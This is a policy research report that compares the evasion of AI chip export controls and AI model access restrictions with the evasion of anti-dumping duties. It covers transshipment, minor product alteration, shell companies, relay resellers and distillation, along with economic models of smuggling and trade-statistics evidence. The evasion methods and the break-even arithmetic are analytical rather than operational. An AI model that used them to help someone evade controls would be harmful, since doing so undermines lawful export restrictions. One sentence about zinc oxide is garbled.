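# Evading AI Chip Controls and Model Access Restrictions: Evidence from Customs Duties, Export Controls and AI Enforcement

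## The restrictions and the main ways around them

Evading AI restrictions means obtaining advanced AI chips, or access to advanced AI models, despite rules that deny them to the buyer. Since October 2022, the United States has required government permission for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The companies that run the leading models refuse service based on a customer's country, ownership or intended use. Buyers get around both kinds of rules through third countries, false labels, redesigned products and front companies.

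Importers have long used all of these methods to escape anti-dumping duties, which are extra import duties that a government charges on a product from a named country because exporters there sell it below its normal value. Governments have acted against this evasion since the 1980s, whereas the chip controls are only four years old. Predictions about how the AI restrictions will fare therefore have to come largely from the older record and from the differences between the two cases.

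### How a duty works

In the United States, a duty usually begins with a complaint from domestic producers. The Commerce Department then investigates whether foreign firms are selling in the US market at less than fair value, and the International Trade Commission investigates whether the imports injure the American industry (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Remedies*, 2024). If both answer yes, Commerce issues an order and customs officers start to collect the duty.

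The duty rate depends on the dumping margin. *How we carry out a dumping investigation*, a British government guide, defines this as the difference between the normal value of the goods and their export price, as a percentage of the export price. A pump with a normal value of $10 and an export price of $8 has a margin of 25%. Investigators calculate margins firm by firm, so two factories that make the same thing in the same country can face very different rates. In the 2020 fiscal year, $18.2 billion of US imports came under anti-dumping orders or the related orders against subsidised goods, and US Customs and Border Protection assessed about $1.8 billion in deposits on them.

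Customs officers have to determine what goods are and where they come from. To classify goods, they use the Harmonized System, which sorts them into more than 5,000 groups with six-digit codes. More than 200 countries and economies use the system, and it covers over 98% of the merchandise in international trade, according to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*. An anti-dumping order describes the product it covers in words and usually lists the matching codes.

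Origin is harder to determine. Customs treats a good that passes through several countries as coming from the one where it last underwent a "substantial transformation", a change that gives the product its essential character. *Rules of Origin, Trade, and Customs* lists three tests for this. Officials can check whether the work changed the good's tariff code, as when leather is made into shoes, how much value the work added, or whether it included a specific manufacturing process named in the rules. There is no single standard rule, and a bicycle assembled in one country from another's parts may pass one test and fail another. The importer declares both code and origin on the entry papers, and customs can inspect only some of what arrives.

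### Circumvention and its three classic methods

Governments have never agreed on a definition of circumvention. This report uses the term to mean changing a product, its route or its paperwork so that a restriction no longer seems to apply. The Trade Remedies Authority's *Economic research into the circumvention of trade remedies* (2022), which the consultancy Frontier Economics prepared for the British agency, notes that many countries' laws do not mention circumvention. *EU Anti-Circumvention Rules* (Vermulst, 2015) explains that the European Union defines it as a change in the pattern of trade that comes from a practice with no sufficient economic reason apart from the duty. The incentive to circumvent is what the British study calls the "wedge" between world prices and protected prices. This report uses the term "price gap" for the difference between what a restricted good costs lawfully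 and what it sells for where the restriction applies.

To illustrate all the methods, suppose the United States charges a 60% anti-dumping duty on bicycle pumps from Country A.

Transshipment is sending goods through a third country to hide their true origin or destination. The exporter ships the pumps to a warehouse in Country B, where workers repack them, and a trader sends them on with papers that give B as the origin. The pumps then enter without the duty. In a real case, after the EU put duties on Chinese leather footwear, the European Commission compared Macao's import and export statistics and concluded that Chinese shoes were passing through Macao on a large scale. Most EU circumvention investigations since the mid-1990s have concerned goods from China, and in many of them the Commission found transshipment.

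Minor alteration is a small change to a product that takes it outside the wording of a restriction while its use stays the same. If the order covers only pumps without a pressure gauge, the factory can add a cheap gauge that few cyclists will look at, and the order no longer covers the pump. Exporters of zinc oxide mixed in silica, which moved the product to another customs code. In another of Vermulst's cases, a Chinese producer slightly changed the ring mechanisms inside office binders. The Commission found that the change saved no money, that every altered mechanism went to the EU, and that nearly all went to the one customer that had asked for the new design. It is hard to think of a reason for the change other than avoiding the duty.

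The third method requires a shell company, a firm with little or no real business that someone sets up to be the buyer, importer, exporter or account holder on paper. Suppose now that Commerce provisionally estimates the duty on pumps at 5%. A trader registers a company with a rented address and no assets, imports $100,000 worth of pumps, declares them truthfully and pays the $5,000 deposit. Some years later, Commerce sets the final rate at 60%. The company owes another $55,000, but it has already closed.

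This trick depends on a US rule under which importers pay an estimated duty at the border and a later review sets the real amount. The process takes more than three years on average, according to the GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress). The Commerce Department says no other major user of these duties works this way. GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2016) estimated that $2.3 billion in bills on goods imported in fiscal years 2001 to 2014 was unpaid. Twenty importers accounted for about half of it, and most of them had stopped importing before their first bill arrived. GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2019) reported that, as of May 2019, $4.5 billion was unpaid on imports up to fiscal year 2018, against more than $20 billion collected. So most importers pay, and a small group accounts for the loss, which is somewhat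 under a fifth of the total.

Exporters can also use another company's name in the exporting country. When the EU taxed Chinese plastic bags, two producers with a 28.8% duty rate sold through a third Chinese company whose rate was 8.4%. That company was not a shell, but using it had the same effect because the duty depended on the name in the paperwork.

### The two AI restrictions

The Commerce Department, which calculates anti-dumping duties, also runs US export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 7 October 2022 BIS issued a rule, described in its later rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that put controls on advanced computing chips and computers that contain them. Sellers need a licence, which is the government's prior permission for a sale. BIS extended this requirement a year later. Since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence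 for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer is located.

The controls have since spread to countries that are not themselves targets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November, extends the licence requirement to most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Diversion is moving a lawfully sold chip or server to a buyer or country not allowed to receive it. Southeast Asia also features in customs cases. The British study found Malaysia in a third of the EU cases that involved Chinese circumvention and Vietnam in about a third of the American ones, and it described the region as a "hub".

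Access restrictions, the rules on which countries, owners or users may use an AI model, come mostly from the companies themselves and vary a good deal. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, sets three of them side by side:

- OpenAI offers no direct access in China but serves firms with Chinese owners in places where it believes it can monitor them.
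- Google serves customers in Hong Kong and Singapore, under terms that forbid distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, stronger one.
- Anthropic refuses Chinese companies and all of their foreign offices.

The three policies thus use different mixes of country, ownership and use rules. Governments have occasionally restricted access themselves. In June 2026, a US directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two Anthropic models, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

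The duty evader's methods carry over to both settings.

| Method | Anti-dumping duty | Chip export control | Model access restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transshipment | Goods pass through a third country and arrive with a false origin | Chips go lawfully to a third country and travel on to a barred buyer | Requests pass through a relay in a permitted country, such as a transfer station, which resells access through its own accounts |
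| Minor alteration | A small change moves the product outside the order's wording | A designer builds a chip that falls just under the speed threshold | A user disguises a forbidden use, such as distillation, as ordinary traffic |
| Shell company | An importer with no assets vanishes before the final bill | A front company poses as the buyer and end user | A front company or foreign subsidiary holds the account |

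The pairing is loosest in the middle row, because a model's customer changes how the request looks, not the product. Evaders also use methods from more than one row. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, divides chip smuggling into four stages (buying the chips, getting past customs controls, leaving port, and transshipment) and identifies 11 tactics across them. Harithas argues that the risk compounds when smugglers combine tactics, and that evasion is therefore probably more common than officials suspect.

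Remote access is a way around chip controls that has no equivalent in the evasion of customs duties. A bicycle pump has to be physically present to be used, but a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving them. The November 2026 rule is largely an attempt to close this route.

### What is lawful and what is not

Some ways of escaping a restriction break no law. If the pump maker closes its plant in Country A and builds a real one in Country B, it owes no duty and has circumvented nothing. The Trade Remedies Authority's study insists on the point, and warns that a government which mistakes genuine relocation for circumvention may breach its World Trade Organization commitments. A minor alteration is often lawful as well, until a ruling extends the order to the altered product. Evasion is breaking the rule outright, usually by a false declaration. (The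 word also serves for all of these methods where their legal status does not matter.)

The distinction between circumvention and evasion has practical consequences. In the EU, Vermulst notes, trade-law measures against circumvention generally apply only to future imports, whereas customs law allows penalties, back-payment of duties and even prison. In the US, the Commerce Department rules on circumvention, while Customs and Border Protection formally investigates evasion under a 2016 statute, as Dunn, Shookman and colleagues describe in detail.

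Chip sales have the same grey zone, since a chip below the threshold is legal to sell until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moves the threshold. Even the 2023 ownership rule became uncertain after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a later regulation that had absorbed it. Exporters asked whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms still needed a licence. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they did. The rules on remote access are even less clear. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

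One company may allow a purchase of AI model access that another prohibits. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three Chinese groups as having possible military ties, but the sales broke no US law and complied with both sellers' policies. If the same subsidiaries had opened accounts with Anthropic, they would have violated its terms. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) objects to this use of subsidiaries.

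### Where the comparison breaks down

A duty evader has to bring the goods into the restricting country, where customs can open the container, test the contents and hold the shipment. An export control has to keep working after the goods have left. Chips may sit for months in a lawful warehouse in Singapore, where American officers have no customs post, and then move on. US rules therefore apply licence requirements to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country, and the 2026 rule applies even to a change of use by a holder who took no part in the original sale. Enforcing these rules depends on records, foreign cooperation and inspections abroad. Timing also matters more for export controls. Detection means learning of an evasion at any time, and interception means stopping the goods or the access before the evader benefits. Customs can still send a bill if it detects duty evasion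 late, provided that someone is left to pay it, but late detection of a diverted chip does not undo the computing that the chip has already done.

Model access is a service, so it crosses no customs post and has no tariff code or country of origin. The provider can judge a user only by an account, a means of payment, a network address and a stream of requests, and location is the weakest of these clues. Google concedes that a purely geographic restriction is easy to get around. But the provider handles every request and can end the service at once, whereas a chip exporter has no such control over a chip it has already sold. In June 2026, OpenAI cut off users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, and it informed the US government. The incentives also differ, because customs gains revenue when it catches an evader, while an AI company that enforces its own rule loses a paying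 customer.

Finally, a duty limits the evader's gross reward. Anyone may import the pumps by paying the 60%, so no buyer has reason to pay a smuggler more than the lawful price plus the duty. Under a ban, the buyers it shuts out have no lawful price to fall back on, so the price gap can grow to whatever the most eager customers will pay. For AI chips, those customers include some of the richest companies in China. A licence requirement can fall anywhere between these cases, depending on how often the government grants licences. In January 2026 BIS moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). If BIS licenses those chips in quantity, the lawful supply should limit what smugglers can charge for them.

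## What economic theory predicts about evasion

Evasion is profitable only if the price gap is wide enough to cover the cost of getting round the restriction and the risk of losing the goods or paying a penalty. Economists have modelled the decision to break the law since the late 1960s, first for crime in general and then for income tax evasion and smuggling. Their models can be combined into a short condition that also applies to AI chips.

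### The models

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when it promises them more than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. On this view offenders need no special psychology, since only their benefits and costs differ from other people's. The expected value of an offence is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms and U the satisfaction that the offender draws from income. Raising p or f makes the offence less attractive. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a tenth more probability deters exactly as much as a tenth more punishment. If they like risk, probability counts for more, and US data on seven major felonies usually pointed that way.

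Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972. Their taxpayer resembles an investor, for whom declared income is a safe asset and hidden income a risky one. The tax rate is t, and a taxpayer who is caught, which happens with probability p, pays a higher rate θ on the hidden income. Some evasion is worthwhile whenever t > pθ. If the penalty rate is double the tax rate, the break-even probability is one half. *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later review, addresses the objection that real audit rates are well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone evades. Sandmo replies that taxpayers may overestimate the risk, that employers report wages directly to the tax office, and that stigma or a bad conscience works like an extra tax on cheating.

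Conscience matters for trade because an established distributor may refuse business it expects to be profitable, and that business can then pass to someone else. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) reports that during Prohibition most lawful brewers and distillers left the market, and firms that were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them.

Smuggling theory began separately, with *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973). In their model, the smuggler escapes the tax but uses real resources, for example by taking a longer route. Bhagwati and Hansen studied whether smuggling makes a country better or worse off, and Sandmo observes that later work gave almost no attention to the risk the individual smuggler takes. A usable condition for evasion therefore has to include both the cost of the smuggling route and the risk of being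 caught and punished.

### The evader's condition

Suppose a smuggler buys a server at price P. Moving it to a barred buyer costs a further cP for freight, false papers and middlemen. The buyer pays (1 + m)P, where m is the mark-up. The authorities intercept the server with probability q, in which case the smuggler loses it.

1. The smuggler spends P + cP, or (1 + c)P, whether or not the server arrives.
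2. The server arrives with probability 1 − q, so the average takings are (1 − q)(1 + m)P.
3. Smuggling pays if (1 − q)(1 + m)P > (1 + c)P.
4. Dividing both sides by (1 + m)P and rearranging gives q < 1 − (1 + c)/(1 + m).

Suppose that the mark-up is 75% and route costs are 10%. Then (1 + c)/(1 + m) is 1.10/1.75, or about 0.63, and smuggling pays as long as the authorities intercept fewer than about 37% of shipments. On $100,000 worth of servers the smuggler lays out $110,000 and hopes to collect $175,000. If a fifth of such shipments are lost, average takings are $140,000 and the profit is $30,000. If two fifths are lost, takings average $105,000 and the smuggler is $5,000 down. (The 75% is only an illustration; observed chip mark-ups belong with the estimates of smuggled volume.)

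If the smuggler also pays a fine of fP on each intercepted server, the condition becomes q < (m − c)/(1 + m + f). A fine equal to the lawful price lowers the break-even from 37% to 24%, and a fine of twice that price lowers it to 17%.

| Mark-up | Break-even interception rate, route costs 10% | Route costs 30% | Route costs 10%, plus a fine equal to the lawful price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | never pays | 7% |
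| 50% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| 75% | 37% | 26% | 24% |
| 100% | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| 200% | 63% | 57% | 48% |

Raising the cost of a smuggling route deters smuggling most when the mark-up is small. At a mark-up of 200%, even tripling the route costs has little effect. Raising the interception rate also deters smuggling more than raising the fine by the same proportion, even if the smuggler is indifferent to risk, because a smuggler who is caught loses the goods as well as paying the fine. At a 75% mark-up and a fine equal to the lawful price, a 10% rise in the interception rate increases the expected loss by 10%, while a 10% rise in the fine increases it by less than 4%.

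The condition assumes that smugglers care only about their average outcome. This is more reasonable for someone who can split the goods into many small lots than for someone with a single large one. Smugglers cannot spread a prison sentence over many lots, so the threat of prison should deter them more than a nominally equivalent fine. They also have to guess q, and outsiders cannot observe it because a successful shipment leaves no record of the smuggling.

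### A duty with a fine

Now suppose the restriction is a 100% duty on bicycle pumps. An honest importer pays P for the pumps and P in duty and sells them for 2P, earning only a normal return. An evader declares a false origin, spends 0.1P on the arrangement, and also sells at 2P, because honest importers set the price. The evader gains 0.9P. If customs later detects the evasion, the evader owes the duty of P and a fine of P. Evasion is profitable on average if 0.9P > q × 2P, that is, if the chance of detection, q, is below 45%.

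Evasion is profitable in expectation when q < (t − c)/θ, where q is the probability of detection, t is the duty rate, c is the route cost, and θ is the duty and fine together. Without route costs, this becomes the tax evader's condition, t > pθ, where p is the probability of detection.

The fine is the main deterrent in this example. If customs collected only the unpaid duty, the evader would lose P when caught, and evasion would be profitable up to a detection rate of 90%. The duty rate matters less than one might expect, because the fine rises with it. With the fine equal to the duty, the break-even detection rate is 25% for a 20% duty, 45% for a 100% duty, and only 48% for a 300% duty.

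Seizing the pumps before sale would cost the evader 2P in lost revenue, the same as the duty and the fine, but only seizure works against an importer who has vanished.

Timing also changes the result for AI model access. A reseller who buys prepaid credit loses only the unused credit when the provider closes the account. With the same 75% mark-up and 10% costs, the break-even probability of closure doubles to 74% if half the credit has been used by then. If two thirds has been used, the business is profitable even if closure is certain. A provider that detects every abusive account may therefore deter nobody if it detects them slowly.

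### Enforcement and the black-market price

So far the mark-up has been a fixed number. In a black market it depends partly on enforcement. Becker and colleagues assume that many suppliers compete, so that the street price settles at the level where the average supplier breaks even. In the notation used above, that price is

(1 + c + qf)P / (1 − q)

With route costs of 10% and no fine, the price rises from 1.375P to 2.2P when the authorities intercept half of shipments instead of a fifth. Profit on each unit that gets through rises from 0.275P to 1.1P, but average profit stays at zero because these gains only cover the losses on intercepted units. Smugglers as a group have no more reason to quit than before, since the higher price fully offsets the higher risk.

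Enforcement still reduces the quantity that reaches buyers, because some of them will not pay the higher price. The size of the reduction depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. Suppose the price rises 60%, from 1.375P to 2.2P. With a constant elasticity of −0.5, roughly the middle of the estimates that Becker and colleagues cite for illegal drugs, deliveries fall by about a fifth and spending on smuggled goods rises by about a quarter. With an elasticity of −1.5, deliveries halve and spending falls by a fifth. So when buyers badly need the good, enforcement increases spending on smuggled goods even as it reduces the supply. Heavier penalties also lead smugglers to spend more on concealment, which lowers q again.

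Demand for restricted AI chips might be of either kind. A laboratory training a frontier model may have no good substitute and a large budget, but a company running an ordinary chatbot can use slower chips or rent computing abroad. These alternatives prevent the offset. A duty, unlike a ban, also prevents it by capping the smuggler's price (here at 2P), so a detection rate above 45% ends the evasion instead of raising its price.

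Becker and colleagues conclude from this difference that a government can allow the good, tax it heavily, and keep up a credible threat against untaxed suppliers, setting the tax so that lawful sellers just undercut illegal ones. Few people then trade illegally, and consumption may fall by more than under the best possible ban. The result applies only partly to chips, because chip controls aim to keep chips from particular buyers, and a tax does not stop buyers who can afford it. Becker and colleagues accept that a ban can be justified if the harm is great enough. At an elasticity of −0.5, the harm from consumption would have to exceed twice its value to the users. Officials who think a chip in a weapons laboratory does that much harm can accept this analysis and still want a ban, at least for that buyer.

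The effect of enforcement also depends on which smugglers it targets. If some smugglers have much lower costs than others, the price depends on the costs of the highest-cost supplier still in business. Becker and colleagues infer that action against large, efficient suppliers cuts their profits but may do little to the price or quantity, while action against small, marginal ones raises the price. Prosecutors have other reasons to pursue the biggest ring, but doing so won't necessarily reduce the flow of goods.

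### Firms with nothing to lose

All the penalties above assume an evader who can pay. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court awards against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Liability deters these parties too little, because they cannot lose more than their assets.

Suppose the pump importer is a shell company with assets of 0.1P, and the owner has already taken out the profit. If customs detects the evasion, the company owes 2P but can lose only 0.1P. Since the gain is 0.9P, evasion is profitable even if detection is certain, and doubling the fine would not change that. This arithmetic is behind the unpaid US duty bills that the GAO counted.

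One remedy is to demand the money in advance, as a bond. To deter the importer, the bond has to exceed 0.9P divided by the probability of detection. That is 0.9P if customs detects every case, 2P if it detects 45%, and 9P, or nine times the value of the pumps, if it detects 10%. Few honest importers could post that much. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds the same drawback more generally: asset requirements can improve behaviour, but they also shut out some parties with few assets who ought to take part. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer can observe how careful the client is, but otherwise it weakens the client's incentive to be careful.

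Becker prefers fines to prison because fines only transfer money, while prisons use up resources. But fines alone fail whenever the harm exceeds what offenders own, and Becker's remedy in those cases is prison. Prison can punish the people behind a company, but only if prosecutors can reach them, which is difficult when a chip smuggler is in the country that wants the chips.

The other parties to the sale are the server maker, the bank, the freight company and the data-centre operator. All have assets, and most also have a reputation and a licence to protect. Making them liable for careless sales puts the expected penalty on companies that would be hurt by it. They may respond by checking their customers, but they may also pass risky business to small intermediaries that may have too little to lose for the penalty to deter them.

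### What a route costs to set up

Some costs of evasion do not depend on the size of the shipment, such as registering companies, finding a willing supplier, recruiting a forwarder and learning which papers customs accepts. Suppose these total $300,000. With a mark-up of 75%, route costs of 10% and an interception rate of 20%, the average profit is 30% of the lawful price, so the route has to carry $1 million worth of goods to recover the $300,000. At an interception rate of 35%, the profit is under 4% and the route has to carry $8 million worth. An interception rate below the break-even rate therefore still drives out small operators, and leaves the trade to those who move large volumes or use a route that someone has already paid for.

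Set-up costs are also lower in some places than in others. *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (Pitt, 1979), the discussion paper behind a 1981 article, gives the best account of why. Between 1955 and 1964, Indonesian traders paid on average almost 37% more for rubber at home than they could earn by exporting it lawfully, yet they still exported some of it lawfully. Bhagwati and Hansen's model could not explain this loss-making trade. Pitt argues that the lawful exports were cover for smuggling. Much of the smuggling took place in daylight at official ports, through false weights, grades and invoices, and a firm that bought a lot of rubber and lawfully exported almost none would have attracted inspectors. On this account, a firm's cost of hiding its smuggling falls as its lawful trade grows.

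Pitt estimated that smugglers carried 41% of Indonesia's rubber trade in 1960. The estimate comes from a regression of lawful exports on the incentive to smuggle and several other factors, and assumes that smuggling was equally easy throughout. In 1962 Indonesia joined an international agreement that capped its coffee exports, and the gap between the home price and the return from lawful export rose from 40–45% to more than 200%. Once exporters had filled the quota, stopping smugglers could no longer increase taxed exports, and Pitt suspects that officials lost interest in enforcement. Governments of countries that chips pass through today are in a similar position, because they gain no revenue from blocking a re-export that only a foreign law forbids.

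Smuggling costs differ between firms as well as between places. In *Smuggling, Camouflaging and Market Structure* (Jensen, Thursby and Thursby, 1988), each importer smuggles only if the duty it saves on a unit exceeds its own cost of smuggling that unit. This cost is lower for managers with experience or with family ties to suppliers and officials. Honest and dishonest importers can share a market as long as competition is imperfect. If low-cost smugglers can enter freely, the price falls until the honest firms leave. The model matches US cigarette sales from 1975 to 1982, when smugglers moved cigarettes from low-tax to high-tax states and used legal sales to hide the smuggling.

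None of these papers models a fixed cost of opening a route, but together they suggest that evasion will concentrate in places that already have a large lawful trade in the same good, with forwarders, warehouses and contacts in place. They also suggest that money spent on contacts has more lasting value than money spent registering a company. Registration is cheaper, but an official can make it worthless by putting the company's name on a list, while the contacts remain usable.

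Redesigning a product also has a fixed cost, but carries no risk of interception while the redesign remains lawful. The designer pays for the new version once and then sells it openly, so a redesign is worthwhile if the profits from the restricted market, after any price reduction for lower performance, exceed its cost. If the rule sets a sharp threshold, a small reduction in speed can recover the whole market.

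### Five predictions

The following predictions are inferences from the models and from the reasoning about set-up costs and thresholds. The papers above did not test them on AI restrictions, and any of them could be wrong.

1. Evasion grows with the price gap. A wider gap raises the break-even interception rate and attracts firms with higher costs. The theory does leave some room for doubt, since in the tax model a higher rate also makes taxpayers poorer and more cautious, though this should matter less to a trader who is free to stay out of the market. Measured effects of duty levels provide the first test: if heavily taxed goods show no more suspicious rerouting than lightly taxed ones, the prediction fails.

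2. When one country closes, evasion moves to the next. A closure forces smugglers to pay the set-up cost again, which they will do wherever the expected profit covers it. Shipments through neighbouring countries with a similar lawful trade should rise soon after, and the total should recover, though not completely, because the smallest operators drop out. If the total falls by as much as the closed route used to carry, nothing has moved.

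3. Sharp thresholds draw products made to fit under them. New models should cluster just below the line, and should follow it when the government moves it. Designers should take this route sooner where the restricted market is large, since the cost of a redesign does not grow with sales.

4. Lists of named firms decay, because firms are cheap to replace. A listing should interrupt trade with the named firm at once and then lose its effect as new companies appear with the same people, addresses or suppliers. The decay should be slower for a firm that owns something hard to rebuild, such as a factory or a long customer history.

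5. Liability works best on parties with something to lose. Fines and damages should change the conduct of manufacturers, banks and large distributors more than that of small traders, for whom seizure, prepayment or prison has to do the work. If large sellers go on supplying doubtful customers after heavy penalties on their competitors, or simply route the same sales through small resellers, this prediction is in trouble.

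## What trade statistics show about rerouted goods

Evasion of trade restrictions is easier to measure than, say, undeclared income, because the exporting country records a shipment when it leaves and the importing country records it again when it arrives. A trader who lies to the second customs office often has no reason to lie to the first. Economists call the paired figures mirror data. They help test the five predictions, since nobody can do that by asking evaders what they did. If Hong Kong records $100 million of shirts leaving for mainland China, and China records $70 million of shirts arriving from Hong Kong, then $30 million of shirts is missing from China's records.

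Part of any such gap has causes other than evasion. Officials misclassify goods, some shipments leave in December and arrive in January, and import values often include freight that export values leave out. Economists therefore compare the gap across products. Clerical errors should be about as common for goods taxed at 20% as at 50%, so if the gap widens with the tax rate, evasion is the likely reason.

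### China's missing imports

Fisman and Wei (2001), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2004, applied this idea to goods that Hong Kong sold to mainland China in 1998. They had usable figures from both sides for 2,043 products. For each one they calculated

gap = log(exports that Hong Kong reported) − log(imports that China reported)

and compared it with the Chinese tax on the product, meaning the tariff plus value-added tax, which averaged 36%. They found that one more percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% wider. For two products that Hong Kong exports in equal amounts, China would record about a quarter less of the one whose tax is ten points higher. At tax rates above about a third, a further increase would therefore lose the Chinese government money, because declared imports would shrink by a larger proportion than the rate rose.

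The average gap was negative, meaning China recorded more goods arriving from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded sending. Fisman and Wei attribute this to goods from elsewhere, especially Taiwan, that passed through Hong Kong and that Chinese officials wrongly counted as Hong Kong's own. The tax is the same either way, so this error should not vary with the tax rate. But because of it, the study can measure only how strongly evasion responds to tax, not the total amount of evasion. The data are also noisy, with tax rates explaining less than 2% of the variation in the gap across products.

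Tariff exemptions provide a check, because traders in a fully exempt product have no tariff to evade. On average, 78% of a product's imports entered China free of tariff. Fisman and Wei found that a higher tax had no effect on the gap for fully exempt products. For products without exemptions, they estimated a response of 16% or 26%, depending on how they treated extreme values, although they call the larger figure unreasonable. Both are far above 3%, which is probably an average of a strong response where the tax applies and no response where it doesn't.

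They also looked for false labels. If bicycle pumps are taxed at 40% and a similar category of pump at 20%, an importer can halve the tax by declaring bicycle pumps as the other kind. If both are taxed at 40%, the false label saves nothing. So if importers relabel goods, a product's gap should depend on the tax on similar products as well as its own. To test this, Fisman and Wei included the average tax on other products under the same four-digit heading in their analysis. With a product's own tax held constant, its gap widened by about 3.6% for each percentage point by which that average was lower.

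The result is clearer for quantities than for values. A one-percentage-point increase in a product's own tax widened the quantity gap by 7.6%, while the same increase in the tax on similar products narrowed it by 7.4%. The two effects almost cancel, so when the tax rises on a whole family of products, the number of missing units hardly changes. The units still arrive, but importers declare them as other products. Fisman and Wei also found weaker evidence that importers understated prices.

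### Trade through Hong Kong

An importer can also pay a specialist to get goods past customs. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2008) examines whether some of Hong Kong's trade as a middleman came from such services. It covers exports from 29 countries to China from 1996 to 2001, when the Chinese tariff was the same whether goods came directly or through Hong Kong. About 23% of this trade went through Hong Kong, and the paper compares that share for each product with the product's tariff.

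The study's preferred estimate is that one more point of tariff raised the share going through Hong Kong by 0.29 points. At the average tariff of 19%, that comes to 5.5 points, or almost a quarter of the indirect trade. This estimate is among the study's larger ones. Comparing each product only with itself over time, which removes the effect of its fixed features, reduced the figure to 0.11 or 0.17 points, depending on the method. Evasion would then explain only about a tenth to a seventh of the indirect trade.

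The relationship disappeared among the tenth of products with the most tariff exemptions, as expected if tariffs are the cause. It also held for standardised goods, which need little sorting, so Hong Kong firms' skill at sorting goods by quality does not explain it. Controlling for the volume of trade, a rough proxy for savings on freight, made no difference either.

Fisman and colleagues quote a 1997 US Department of Agriculture report that put the cost of bringing a 40-foot container of fresh fruit from Hong Kong to a nearby mainland city through "unofficial channels" at about $4,000 to $6,000, usually much less than the official route. This is the route cost in the evader's condition, and it was modest for a full container. Their findings fit Pitt's argument that lawful trade provides cover for smuggling, although a study of a single trading hub cannot show that evaders prefer large hubs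 to small ones.

### Following goods through a third country

Rerouting to avoid an anti-dumping duty involves three countries, so a single pair of records is not enough to detect it. *Anti-dumping Duty Circumvention through Trade Re-routing* (Liu and Shi, 2016) combines data on two trade flows, China's exports to a third country and US imports from that country.

When the United States puts a duty on a Chinese product, American buyers may lawfully turn to other suppliers, and Chinese firms may lawfully look for other customers. Economists call the first effect trade diversion and the second trade deflection. Liu and Shi explain in a later summary that these effects should normally show up in different countries. A country whose own factories are expanding to supply the United States has less need for the same product from China. If a country suddenly buys more of the product from China and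 sells more of it to the United States, rerouting is a better explanation.

Liu and Shi used monthly trade figures for 2002 to 2006 to compare products under US anti-dumping investigation with a control group of other products under the same four-digit heading. They estimated how closely US imports from each third country followed Chinese exports to that country, before and after the preliminary duty. The figures below are elasticities, the percentage change in US imports associated with a 1% change in Chinese exports.

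| | Before the duty | After the duty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products under a duty | −0.007 | 0.013 | +0.020 |
| Similar products without one | 0.002 | 0.010 | +0.008 |

The link between Chinese exports to a third country and US imports from that country strengthened for both groups, but by 0.012 more for products under a duty. With almost 1.8 million observations, this difference is statistically significant, but it is very small. Even after a duty, a doubling of Chinese exports to a third country went with less than 1% more US imports from it. Liu and Shi call the average effect modest but say it may be underestimated, partly because monthly figures are noisy and some exporters may not report the Chinese leg.

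The way Liu and Shi handled zeros could bias their estimate in either direction. In many months a country bought none of a product, and because zero has no logarithm, they added one dollar to every figure. Zhu (2017), in *Multi-product Exporters and Antidumping*, warns that estimates made this way can depend on the unit of measurement, so counting in thousands of dollars might give a different answer. Liu and Shi partly address this by re-estimating without any combination of country and product that had no trade in either direction throughout the period, which raised the estimate slightly, to 0.014.

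The pattern across countries and goods strengthens the case. The link was stronger for third countries that add less distance to the journey and for those with more ethnic Chinese residents, who might help exporters find partners and obtain local certificates of origin. Both features lower the cost of a route, which should matter under the theory. The effect was also concentrated in standardised goods, whose true origin is harder to tell. For goods with brands or distinctive designs, it was close to zero when measured by value and less than half as large when measured by quantity.

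AI chips are highly distinctive, but this offers only limited protection against smuggling. Unlike duty evaders, who have to hide where a product comes from, chip smugglers have to hide where it is going, and a chip's design doesn't reveal its destination.

Liu and Shi's result held when they accounted for several rival explanations, including US free-trade agreements with third countries, ordinary US tariffs, quotas on Chinese clothing and duties imposed by other countries. In the version published in 2019, they also tried another control group and quarterly data.

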